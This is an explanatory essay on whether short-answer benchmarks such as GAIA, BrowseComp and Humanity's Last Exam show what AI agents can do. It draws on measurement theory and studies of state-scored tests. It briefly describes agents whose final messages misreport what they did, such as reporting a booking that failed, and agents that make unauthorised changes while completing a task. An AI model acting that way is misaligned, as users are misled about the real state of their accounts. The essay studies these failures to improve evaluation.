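# Can short-answer benchmarks measure what AI agents can do?

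## What short-answer and interactive benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress. Benchmarks for language models usually resemble school exams, in which the model answers questions and a program compares its answers with a key. A short-answer benchmark is any test that compares a brief final answer with a key.

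People now also use language models to carry out tasks, such as repairing software, changing bookings or filling in spreadsheets, and there are separate tests for this, called interactive benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that more than 200 have appeared since 2024. Interactive benchmarks are harder to run than question sets, so short-answer scores are still easier to obtain. Whether those scores also indicate how well a model carries out tasks is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. That depends first on what each kind of test has the model do.

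### Agents, actions and states

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to move Thursday's dental appointment to the first slot next week that does not clash with work. The assistant opens the person's calendar and looks up free times on the clinic's booking site. It books Tuesday at 10:00, cancels the Thursday appointment, updates the calendar and replies, "Tuesday at 10:00."

An assistant that works like this is an agent, a language model that repeatedly takes actions through tools and receives the results until it stops. Its environment is whatever it acts on and observes, in this case the calendar, the booking site and the person. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, such as the calendar entries before the agent starts. Read actions, such as opening the calendar or looking up free times, only obtain information. Write actions, such as booking, cancelling or editing,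 change the state. The trajectory is the full record of the run: messages, actions, tool results and final output. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software that supplies the tools, the prompts and the loop that passes each result back to the model.

The final message can misreport the state or leave out part of it. The agent might tell the person that the appointment is on Tuesday at 10:00 when the booking site returned an error and no appointment exists. It might also send the same message after booking Tuesday without cancelling Thursday, and the clinic would then charge the person for a missed visit.

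### Three tests from one errand

A test maker could turn this errand into a closed-book benchmark by pasting the calendar and the clinic's free times into the prompt and asking for the first slot that fits. The model has no tools or environment. It reasons from the text and writes "Tuesday 10:00", and a program checks the string.

In an answer-scored tool benchmark, the agent itself has to open the calendar and the booking site, but the scoring program still checks only for the answer "Tuesday 10:00".

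A state-scored benchmark tests whether the agent made the requested change. When the agent stops, a program checks that the clinic's records and the calendar show one booking on Tuesday, none on Thursday, and no other changes. SWE-bench, tau-bench and Gaia2 all work this way. In SWE-bench, an agent edits a real code repository to fix a reported problem, and unit tests then run on the edited code. In tau-bench, the agent serves simulated customers, and in Gaia2 it works in simulated apps.

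The closed-book test is the only one that involves no interaction with an environment. The answer-scored tool test is also scored as a percentage of correct short answers, so the two are easy to confuse, but an agent that does well on the tool test has had to search, open files and react to what it found. Neither score depends on whether the agent changed anything in the environment correctly.

### GAIA, from prompt to score

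*GAIA* is an early benchmark that tests general assistants' tool use and scores their answers. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) describe its 466 questions as simple for people but tedious. Most require finding information and transforming it. One asks how many people enrolled in a January–May 2018 clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website.

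Before this question, the agent receives standard instructions to report its thoughts and finish with a marked final answer. The answer must be a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. The agent must write numbers without commas, and without units unless the question requires them.

The person who wrote the question recorded eight steps for solving it: find the NIH site through a search engine, open it, search for "h pylori acne", narrow the results to clinical trials, open the matching trial, check its dates, switch to the tabular view, and scroll down to the actual enrolment. The answer is 90. Finding it took eight minutes and required one tool, a web browser. An agent may take another route, but every step in this one is a read action, and none changes the trial registry.

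A program then quickly scores the final answer by comparing it with the key, after a little normalisation that depends on whether the key is a number, a string or a list. Mialon and colleagues call this quasi-exact match. It allows for differences in formatting. On a question about a fast-food chain's food sales, GPT-4 wrote "$89706.00" where the key had 89706.00, and the answer counted as correct. There is no partial credit, and a model gets no credit for admitting that it can't find the answer. When GPT-4 without web access explained that it could not look up where some insect specimens had ended up and answered "Unable to provide", it scored zero, the same as a model that named the wrong city.

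GAIA sorts its questions into three levels by the steps and tools that its annotators used. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions may need any number of steps and tools. These boundaries are loose, and the clinical trial question is in Level 1 even though it has eight steps. Two more annotators independently answered each new question to check that it had a single correct answer. Of 623 draft questions, 68% passed unchanged, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of annotator time. They published the annotated answers to 166 questions and withheld the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard.

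When the benchmark was first released, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins, the add-on tools of the time, scored 15%. The model solved 30% of Level 1, 10% of Level 2 and none of Level 3. Both overall scores are somewhat inflated. The researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question, which a user's assistant would have to do for itself. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14% on Level 1 and under 1% on Level 2. The human score comes from the annotators who validated the questions, and it covers only the questions that survived validation, which required at least one of the two annotators to match the question writer's answer.

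Those results are out of date. In runs from the spring of 2026, Shi and colleagues found that leading models scored above 90% on 13 of 54 benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that were once difficult for models. Some GAIA questions were still hard enough to be included in Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 audited tasks that Shi and colleagues drew from tasks on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of 18 trials. Newer models have come out since that selection.

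### BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam

BrowseComp, from 2025, also gives agents tools and scores their answers, but it focuses on web search. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the writers of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions worked backwards. They picked a person, place or thing, chose properties that together single it out, and asked for whatever has those properties. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Checking a proposed series takes a few lookups, but finding the right one could mean going through a great many casts.

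The writers made sure that another person could not answer the questions correctly within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research both failed. The resulting questions test persistence. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, says they require rewording queries repeatedly, combining evidence from several pages, and eliminating candidates that meet only some of the conditions. These are real agent skills, though they are all reading skills, and a closed-book test does not exercise the searching.

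Early scores on BrowseComp were also low. Most systems scored under 10%, and the best reached about 50% using specialised methods and a lot of computation per question. Allabadi and colleagues tested an open-source research agent and two commercial ones on a sample of 60 questions, and none of the three answered any correctly. Their improved version of the open-source agent scored 10%. Later increases are harder to interpret because, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns, the benchmark's questions and answers have been spreading through papers, leaderboards and logs. An agent searching the live web might find an answer that someone has posted.

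*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-book benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact short answer. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and the answer must be a number.

The exam accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for expert review. The first published scores, from 3% for GPT-4o to 13% for o3-mini, were therefore low partly because of how the questions were selected, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They expected scores to rise quickly and thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

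### Where interaction begins

Harbor offers a check on the three designs. It is a software library for running agents in isolated environments, and Shi and colleagues used it to bring more than 80 benchmarks into a common format. They sort benchmarks by interaction mode:

- Agentic benchmarks assume repeated interaction with an environment, and running them without agent abilities would be infeasible or would go against their design. SWE-bench is one.
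- Non-agentic benchmarks ask for an answer from the prompt alone. Humanity's Last Exam is one.
- Modified-agentic benchmarks started out as single-pass tests, typically of coding, but letting an agent work with files and run code measurably changes the result.

Harbor's non-agentic class closely matches the closed-book design. Its agentic class covers the other two designs, since an agent needs a browser to answer GAIA's clinical trial question as intended and needs access to the files to repair a repository. Both schemes therefore place the start of interaction at the same point. Harbor's scheme does not record what the grader checks, which matters more for judging whether an agent can make changes.

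The same questions can be used with more than one interaction mode, so Shi and colleagues' treatment of interaction mode as a property of the benchmark seems too simple. SimpleQA tests recall with 4,326 short factual questions, but Harbor's version gives the agent internet access, so it can look up answers instead. On Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, agents that wrote code to compute their answers scored substantially higher than models that answered directly.

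In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-27B the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, once without tools and once inside each of three scaffolds. Without tools, the model got 159 right. In each scaffold, it solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed without tools, but failed on 18 to 36 that it had solved without them. The questions and answer key were the same throughout, but the tools changed which questions the system could answer and, in this case, lowered the total. A score on a well-known question set therefore means little for agents unless we know whether the model had tools and which scaffold it ran in.

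Agents in Harbor often submit their answers by writing to a file. For GPQA-Diamond, the agent saves a letter, and a program compares it with the answer key. Saving the letter is technically a write action, but the file only records the answer. A benchmark is state-scored in a useful sense when the scored state is what the task was about, such as a booking or repaired code.

### Why designers chose short answers

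The designers had good reasons for using short answers, and most still hold. Mialon and colleagues found problems with each alternative available in 2023. Human grading becomes impractical as outputs grow longer and more specialised. Grading by another language model makes the score depend on that model's weaknesses, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. Closed test environments with a fixed set of tools may measure how well an assistant has learned those particular tools. Short factual answers avoid these problems. They are quick to grade, two laboratories will give the same output the same score, and nobody has to decide which route to the answer was best.

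State-scored tests are also a burden to maintain. Each has its own task format, environment and scoring procedure, so running *m* benchmarks with *n* agents can require on the order of *m* × *n* separate integrations. Harbor is designed to reduce that to *m* + *n*. Its large evaluation, with 54 benchmarks and four scaffolds, would need 58 integrations instead of 216.

Short-answer scoring can require some judgment. Phan and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to decide whether an answer matched the key, because the same number can be written as a fraction or a decimal. Even when the scoring is repeatable, an agent's run on the live web may not be, because a Wikipedia article may change between the day someone writes a question and the day an agent reads it. GAIA's questions often specify a date or version for this reason.

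Mialon and colleagues also made a more ambitious argument, comparing GAIA to proof of work, in which a computer must solve a problem that takes great effort to solve but almost none to check. Bitcoin miners, for instance, try enormous numbers of inputs until one produces an output of the required form, and anyone can confirm the result with a single calculation. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the work was done. Similarly, they reasoned, if GAIA's answers appear nowhere in plain text, an agent that produces one must have carried out the steps needed to find it.

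Proof of work is convincing because it has no known shortcuts, but GAIA has some, so the analogy is only partly right. GPT-4 without any tools solved some questions that annotators had needed a browser to answer, mostly because it had memorised facts that the intermediate steps were supposed to uncover. Mialon and colleagues expected the benchmark to decay as its answers leaked into training data. They listed the ability to inspect an agent's reasoning as a safeguard, but the score does not take that reasoning into account. A correct answer to a long GAIA question is still decent evidence that the system can find and combine information, though weaker evidence about how it did so.

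### What the makers left out

GAIA's questions require no action on a website beyond clicking, so they exclude write actions such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. According to GAIA, testing these actions on real sites without spamming them would take careful thought. The paper leaves that to future work and points readers to closed test environments that other researchers had built. The dental errand requires a write action, so GAIA does not cover it.

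GAIA also doesn't score how an agent reaches its answer, because several paths can be correct and Mialon and colleagues knew of no simple way to grade them. An agent that hits a broken page, notices and finds another source gets the same mark for a correct answer as one that never met a problem. An agent that recovers well from four failures but gets the last calculation wrong receives no credit. The questions are also more precise than real requests, because each must have exactly one answer. Mialon and colleagues note that a real user would ask something underspecified and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one, but GAIA doesn't measure whether an agent does either.

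The GAIA paper says that a system able to solve the benchmark would "arguably be a competent General AI" on a published scale of AI levels. That is generous given the benchmark's exclusions, and it is hard to see how a test without write actions could support the claim by itself. Phan and colleagues claimed less for Humanity's Last Exam. They wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", because the exam poses structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research.

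A short answer can provide some information about write actions if the question is designed for it. Mialon and colleagues suggest testing an image generator by having it make a complex series of changes to an image, then asking a factual question that it can answer only if it made the changes correctly. This works only if there is no other way to get the answer. In the dental errand, an agent can work out "Tuesday at 10:00" from the free times without booking anything. Even a well-chosen question covers only the part of the state it asks about, so the Thursday appointment could still be in place.

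## What measurement theory says a short answer can show

Psychologists wanted to measure things like anxiety and intelligence, but could observe only what people did on a test. They developed validity theory to justify drawing conclusions about such traits from test behavior, and the theory applies to benchmarks as well.

### Constructs, samples and predictors

The classic statement of construct validity is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." In one of its examples, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence,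 because X might measure academic ambition instead. If X does measure proneness to anxiety, scores should correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, for example, but not with career aims.

An agent's score of 70% on GAIA's questions is an observed result, like the correlation with sweating. The claim that the agent is a capable assistant needs the same kind of further evidence as the claim about anxiety.

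Sometimes a tester doesn't need a construct. If the test items are a fair sample of the work the tester cares about, the test has content validity. If scores correlate with an outcome the tester cares about, the test has criterion validity, whatever it looks like. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something the employer does care about.

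For someone who wants an assistant to look up facts, GAIA is close to a sample of the work. For someone who wants appointments moved, it is more like the block test: it may predict success, but somebody has to show that it does. Even a closed-book exam would be a good way to choose agents if it predicted their performance well enough. To substitute one test for another, however, Cronbach and Meehl require that the two correlate so closely that neither has any reliable variation of its own.

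### Two ways a score can mislead

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same GAIA score can therefore be good evidence that an agent can find facts but poor evidence that it can manage a calendar. Messick described two main threats to validity.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. A closed-book exam used to measure agents leaves out all actions, and GAIA leaves out write actions.

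Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. This can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because the questions are difficult to read. An agent can similarly find the right number but lose the point because the grader rejects its format. Construct-irrelevant variance can also make a test too easy, as in Messick's example of a sight-reading exam in which some musicians already know the piece. GPT-4 had a similar advantage when it relied on memory to answer GAIA questions that annotators had needed a browser to solve.

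Remembered answers inflate a score that is meant to show an agent can find information it doesn't already have, but they don't matter if the score is meant to show that users will get correct answers. Messick wanted direct evidence that test-takers use the processes a test is meant to sample, and suggested having them think aloud. The closest equivalent for an agent is its trajectory, the record of the steps it took, which doesn't affect a short-answer score.

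Both threats also apply to interactive tests. Messick thought they were present in every assessment. He was writing largely about realistic simulations and portfolios of students' work, which schools were adopting because they seemed more authentic than exams. Realistic settings also contain clues. If a simulated clinic has only one free appointment, an agent can book the right one without understanding the request.

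### From a score to performance in use

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as the checking of an argument. The tester writes down every inference between the responses on the test and the intended use of the score, along with the assumptions behind each, and then asks how plausible they are. A short-answer score needs three inferences before it can tell a user what an agent will do:

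1. The score reflects an ability to answer questions of this kind.
2. An agent that can answer such questions can also act well, which includes making the right changes, leaving other things alone and repairing its own errors.
3. An agent that acts well in tests will act well for real users, with their own accounts and software.

A short-answer score best supports the inference that an agent can answer questions of the same kind, though even that inference can fail. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were abilities. Models may have seen the questions in training, answer keys contain errors, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score considerably. Chance also adds a margin of error, which is nearly six points either way for a score of 50% on GAIA's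 300 leaderboard questions, if those questions are a random sample of their kind. The two commercial research agents that Allabadi and colleagues tested got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right, which is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 5%.

Kearns suggests combining many benchmarks so that their separate errors average out. This works for independent errors, such as an occasional mistake in an answer key, but not if a model has seen most of the benchmarks in training, because that shifts all its scores in the same direction. It is also hard to tell what the combined score measures. When Kearns applied standard factor analysis, which is used to find a few underlying abilities behind many scores, the dominant factor seemed mostly to track model size. Two benchmarks that test quite different things can therefore correlate because larger models do better on both. Kearns's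 own method separates size from ability, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an alternative based on scaling laws.

Another remedy is to change the test each time. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test in which agents work with files, spreadsheets and databases whose contents a program randomises. It has 19 question templates with 30 random versions of each, and most models took all of them eight times. An agent asked for the total sales in a database can't have memorised the answer, because the program has just generated the data.

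**Acting well.** The main threat here is underrepresentation, and it is hard to judge how much a test leaves out without saying what "acting well" includes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three attributes of a finished customer-service task: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. An agent can do well on one and badly on another, which a single total hides. Messick made a similar complaint about a mathematics placement test, where strength in some algebra skills could make up for weakness in others. Letting strengths offset weaknesses can be a mistake when scoring agents, because being very good at finding free times does not make up for booking two when only one was needed.

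Philosophers of measurement disagree about how to define such a construct. Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if a real attribute causes its scores. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its place in a network of predictions about other measurable things. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account. He argues that it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and that Kane's approach gives little help in deciding what is being measured.

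The two approaches complement each other because Kane's chain shows where an argument about agents needs evidence, and a network ties "agent capability" to predictions that could prove false. One such prediction is that as tasks get longer, agents that repair their errors should lose less accuracy than agents that don't. If they lost just as much, either the test of repair or the theory would need revising.

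**Performance in use.** State-scored tests depend as much as short-answer tests do on the inference from test scores to performance in use. Many of them use a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates on tau-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people from four countries, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also politer and asked more questions.

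Caban proposes that losses of validity multiply along a pipeline. If task design keeps 70% of the valid signal, simulated users 80% and grading 75%, then at most 42% survives (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42). He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and the figure depends heavily on assuming that the losses are independent. Suppose the percentages are shares of test items with trustworthy results. Then 70% of the items survive if the three problems overlap as much as possible, but only 25% survive if they never overlap. The general warning is still sound, because three inferences that are each fairly safe can together make a weak argument.

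### How often benchmark designers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark papers support such inferences. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. For each benchmark, 29 experts then recorded what its designers claimed to measure, what tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

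| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used exact matching for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| Used exact matching alone | 40.7% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

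The comparison with a more realistic setting is the most relevant to agents, and more than two-thirds of the papers left it out. The percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to use judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024, before most interactive benchmarks appeared, and excludes tests that companies released without a conference paper.

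Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short answers, and judge it "generally valid" for school mathematics. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning. The questions and grading are the same under both interpretations, but the second requires a further inference from school mathematics to logical reasoning.

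### The same answer in different states

An agent's answers can show only so much about its actions, and better questions and graders can't always remove this limit. Suppose a run ends with an answer *a* and leaves the environment in state *s*. A short-answer grader computes a score *f*(*a*, *k*), where *k* is the answer key. The function *f* can be a simple string comparison or a language model with pages of grading instructions.

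Now take two agents, A and B, that give the same answer to every question but leave different states:

*a*<sub>A</sub> = *a*<sub>B</sub>, but *s*<sub>A</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>B</sub>.

Then *f*(*a*<sub>A</sub>, *k*) = *f*(*a*<sub>B</sub>, *k*) for every possible *f*, because the state is not one of its inputs. Adding questions doesn't distinguish the agents if their answers still agree. If the agents' answers vary from run to run, but both agents give each answer with the same probability, their expected scores are equal too.

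For example, a user asks two agents to book a half-hour meeting with a colleague, Priya, at the earliest time both people are free, and to report the time. Both agents read the calendars and find Wednesday at 14:00. Agent A creates the meeting and receives a confirmation. Agent B creates the meeting, but the calendar service times out before confirming it, so the agent sends the request again. Both then reply, "Wednesday at 14:00." This matches the answer key, so both get full marks, even though Agent B has left two meetings in the calendar and Priya has two invitations.

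Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, build this kind of uncertainty into twelve types of task. The agent's first attempt to change something returns an ambiguous status. In one version of the environment the change has taken effect, and in the other it has not, but the agent gets the same reply in both. Applied to the meeting, three simple policies lead to the following numbers of bookings:

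| What the agent does after the unclear reply | Bookings if the first request worked | Bookings if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again | 2 | 1 |
| Assumes that it worked | 1 | 0 |
| Opens the calendar and books again only if the meeting is missing | 1 | 1 |

All six runs can end with the message "Wednesday at 14:00", and a short-answer grader would give them all full marks. Only the agent that opens the calendar leaves exactly one booking in both cases. The same logic that limits the grader limits the agent here: the unclear reply is identical in both cases, so no rule based on that reply alone can be right in both. The agent needs a read action. (Some real booking systems avoid duplicates by giving each request an identifier, in which case sending it again is harmless.)

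Adding the question "How many meetings with Priya are there on Wednesday?" with the key "one" would not help much. An agent that doesn't know about the duplicate will say "one" and get another point, while an agent that looks and reports two will not get the point.

Evaluators could still use answers to predict states. If right answers nearly always came with right states, a short-answer score would be a convenient substitute for checking the calendar. But evaluators would first have to check many calendars to learn how often this happens, and the rate could differ between agents.

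*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents make unwanted changes while still achieving a successful result. Its test has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and each task lists the writes that the user has authorised. Any other write that the agent carries out counts as damage. For instance, if a user asks an agent to cancel one occurrence of a weekly meeting, and the agent cancels that occurrence and then the whole series, cancelling the series is damage.

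Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised write. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any write counted as unauthorised. On the 156 unambiguous tasks the share was 4.1%, which is the better guide to ordinary errands. All of these runs had passed a check that the environment showed the requested outcome, which is a stricter test than a short answer. Even 4.1% would matter to someone who gives an agent dozens of errands a week.

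### When an answer proves that the agent acted

This argument assumes that agents can give the same answer after leaving different states, which a test designer can try to prevent. Suppose the clinic's booking site issues a random six-digit code with every appointment. If the test asks for the code, an agent that has booked nothing has almost no chance of answering correctly. The grader still compares a short string with a record, but a match is now strong evidence of a write action. Security contests have long used this method, with contestants proving a break-in by submitting a secret string from the target machine.

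The strength of the evidence depends on how easily an agent could answer without acting. Let *h* be the share of runs in which the agent carries out the action, and *g* the chance that it gives the right answer when it has not. If every agent that acts also answers correctly, the probability that a right answer came from an agent that acted is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*g*).

Suppose that half of all runs include the action. With the six-digit code, *g* is about one in a million, so a right answer is practically conclusive evidence that the run included the action. With a four-option multiple-choice question, a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, so a right answer raises the probability to 80%. In the dental errand, the answer can be inferred from the free times alone, so *g* is close to 1 and a right answer leaves the probability at about 50%.

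The image-editing test that Mialon and colleagues proposed relies on the same idea. A tester could ask a system to rotate a picture of coloured tiles, delete every tile that touches a red one and then say how many are left. If the system makes a mistake early on, the count will probably be wrong. If the series of edits is long enough, a right answer would be persuasive evidence that the system made them correctly.

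This can fail in several ways, probably most often because the system finds another route to the answer. A model that can see the tiles could work out the count with a few lines of code, without producing the edited picture. In GAIA, models that could not open files or view images still solved some questions that seemed to require those abilities, because the answer could be reached in a way the annotators had not used.

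Memorised facts are easier to deal with. A model may have memorised what is in a famous photograph, for example, but random data of the kind Roig uses mostly removes this problem, as does a random booking code.

Side effects are much harder to rule out. The clinic's code proves that an appointment exists, but not that there is only one or that the agent left the rest of the calendar as it should be. Likewise, a designer can't tell from the number of remaining tiles whether the agent saved its edits over the user's only copy of the picture. The designer can add a question for each mishap they can think of, but agents will cause others. Comparing the states before and after the run doesn't require such a list. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes an evaluator for business tasks that works this way and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

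In principle, one short answer could cover the whole state. The test could require the agent to finish by reporting a checksum, a short string that a program computes from the full contents of the calendar and the clinic's records. With a good checksum, almost any difference in the contents would produce a different string. This is the strongest version of the reply, and it defeats the formal argument for any information the checksum covers. But it works only because the string summarises the state, so the test would be state-scored, with the agent delivering the result. It would be simpler and safer for the grader to compute the string. The method also needs a single correct final state, and it can miss things that happened earlier. If an agent books the wrong day and then deletes the booking, the calendar may look correct even though Priya has already received an invitation.

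The formal argument also applies in reverse, because no function of the state can distinguish two agents that leave identical states but tell the user different things. Users need a true report of a booking as well as the right booking. An agent might also make the right reservation but disclose a hotel's confidential classification. *One Success Isn't Reliability* adds a check of the final message in 30 of its cases for reasons of this kind.

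### How errors accumulate in long tasks

A test of single steps can also miss an agent's ability to recover from errors, which matters more in longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error will complete it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A second agent also gets 99% of steps right at the first attempt, but it notices and repairs 80% of its errors. Only a fifth of its errors remain, so a step ends badly 0.2% of the time, and the agent completes the task with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. In general, if *p* is the accuracy per step, *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs and *n* the number of steps, the probability of success is

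(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

| Steps | 99% per step, no repair | 99% per step, 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

With repair, the agent can handle tasks five times as long at the same success rate. Halving the error rate without repair would help less, raising success over 100 steps from 37% to about 61%. A test that grades only the first attempt at a single step gives the agent 99% with or without repair, because it measures *p* but not *r*.

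A long tool-use task scored on its final answer does better, since an agent that recovers from a broken page is more likely to reach the right answer. But the score combines accuracy per step with the ability to recover. An agent with 99.8% accuracy per step and no ability to recover would also complete 82% of the 100-step tasks. If unreliable software added four percentage points to the error rate at each step, the agent that repairs 80% of its errors would finish about 37% of the tasks, while the one that repairs none would finish about 1%.

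These calculations assume that every step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before, and that a repair fully undoes the damage. Real runs may well break both assumptions. Although an agent can delete a duplicate meeting, it can't unsend an email. Errors may also cluster. If an agent fails 10% of steps in one task out of ten and none in the others, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks without repairing anything. If an agent's first error confuses it and leads to more, it could recover much less often than its repair rate on isolated errors suggests. Even setting aside differences in recovery, agents with the same single-step accuracy can therefore get very different results on long tasks.

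## Studies that compare scores across many models

Short-answer benchmarks can't show what an agent changed, but their scores might still predict which models will do well as agents. If so, the benchmarks would have criterion validity, and a company choosing a model could use them instead of more expensive agent tests. Researchers check for this by giving the same models both kinds of test and comparing the scores.

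### How to read a correlation

Most of these studies report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how similarly two tests order the same models. In the usual version, Spearman's,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models take an exam and an agent test. If the top two swap places on the agent test and so do the bottom two, then Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. If the model that came first in the exam comes last as an agent, and the others each move up one place, ρ is 0. With five models, one surprising result can turn a perfect correlation into none at all.

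Even a dozen models give an imprecise estimate of the correlation. If 12 models give a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. With 100 models, it would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. (These intervals are calculated by converting ρ to *z* = artanh ρ, which has a standard error of roughly 1/√(*n* − 3).) Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, but many come from the same few families.

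*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, gives two examples of small samples being misleading. Among the first nine models, one safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. Two of the safety measures seemed to conflict when the audit covered seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but that correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

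Correlations also depend on how much the models differ. Almost any test can tell a small model from 2023 apart from a leading model of 2026, so a study that includes both will find that exams and agent tests agree. Among models with nearly equal exam scores, agreement is much weaker, which statisticians call restriction of range. Let *r* be the correlation in a wide group of models, and *u* the spread of exam scores in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the wide one. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation in the narrower group is

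*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, this comes to 0.46. Someone deciding whether to replace an old model can rely on the correlation of 0.9, but for choosing between this month's leading models, the correlation is only 0.46.

### A common factor behind the scores

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which means that two tests put roughly three out of four pairs of models in the same order. The median was only modestly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68). Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of models compared. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that benchmarks that span many years show higher correlations, because models released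 years apart differ on almost any task.

Factor analyses mostly find one dominant factor in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one that accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. But Kearns describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, by Burnell and colleagues, that found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicts as a sign that the analyses don't cover a diverse enough set of abilities.

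Researchers have used this pattern to predict agent performance since at least 2024, when Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reduced public scores on standard benchmarks for about 100 models to a few numbers per model, and showed that those numbers predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tests.

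More recent work also suggests that agents' performance depends heavily on general ability. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation in agents' scores than the scaffold did. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments to find which internal features of a language model represent a given concept. The agents' ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with a general index that combines many benchmarks, though the comparison covered at most ten models.

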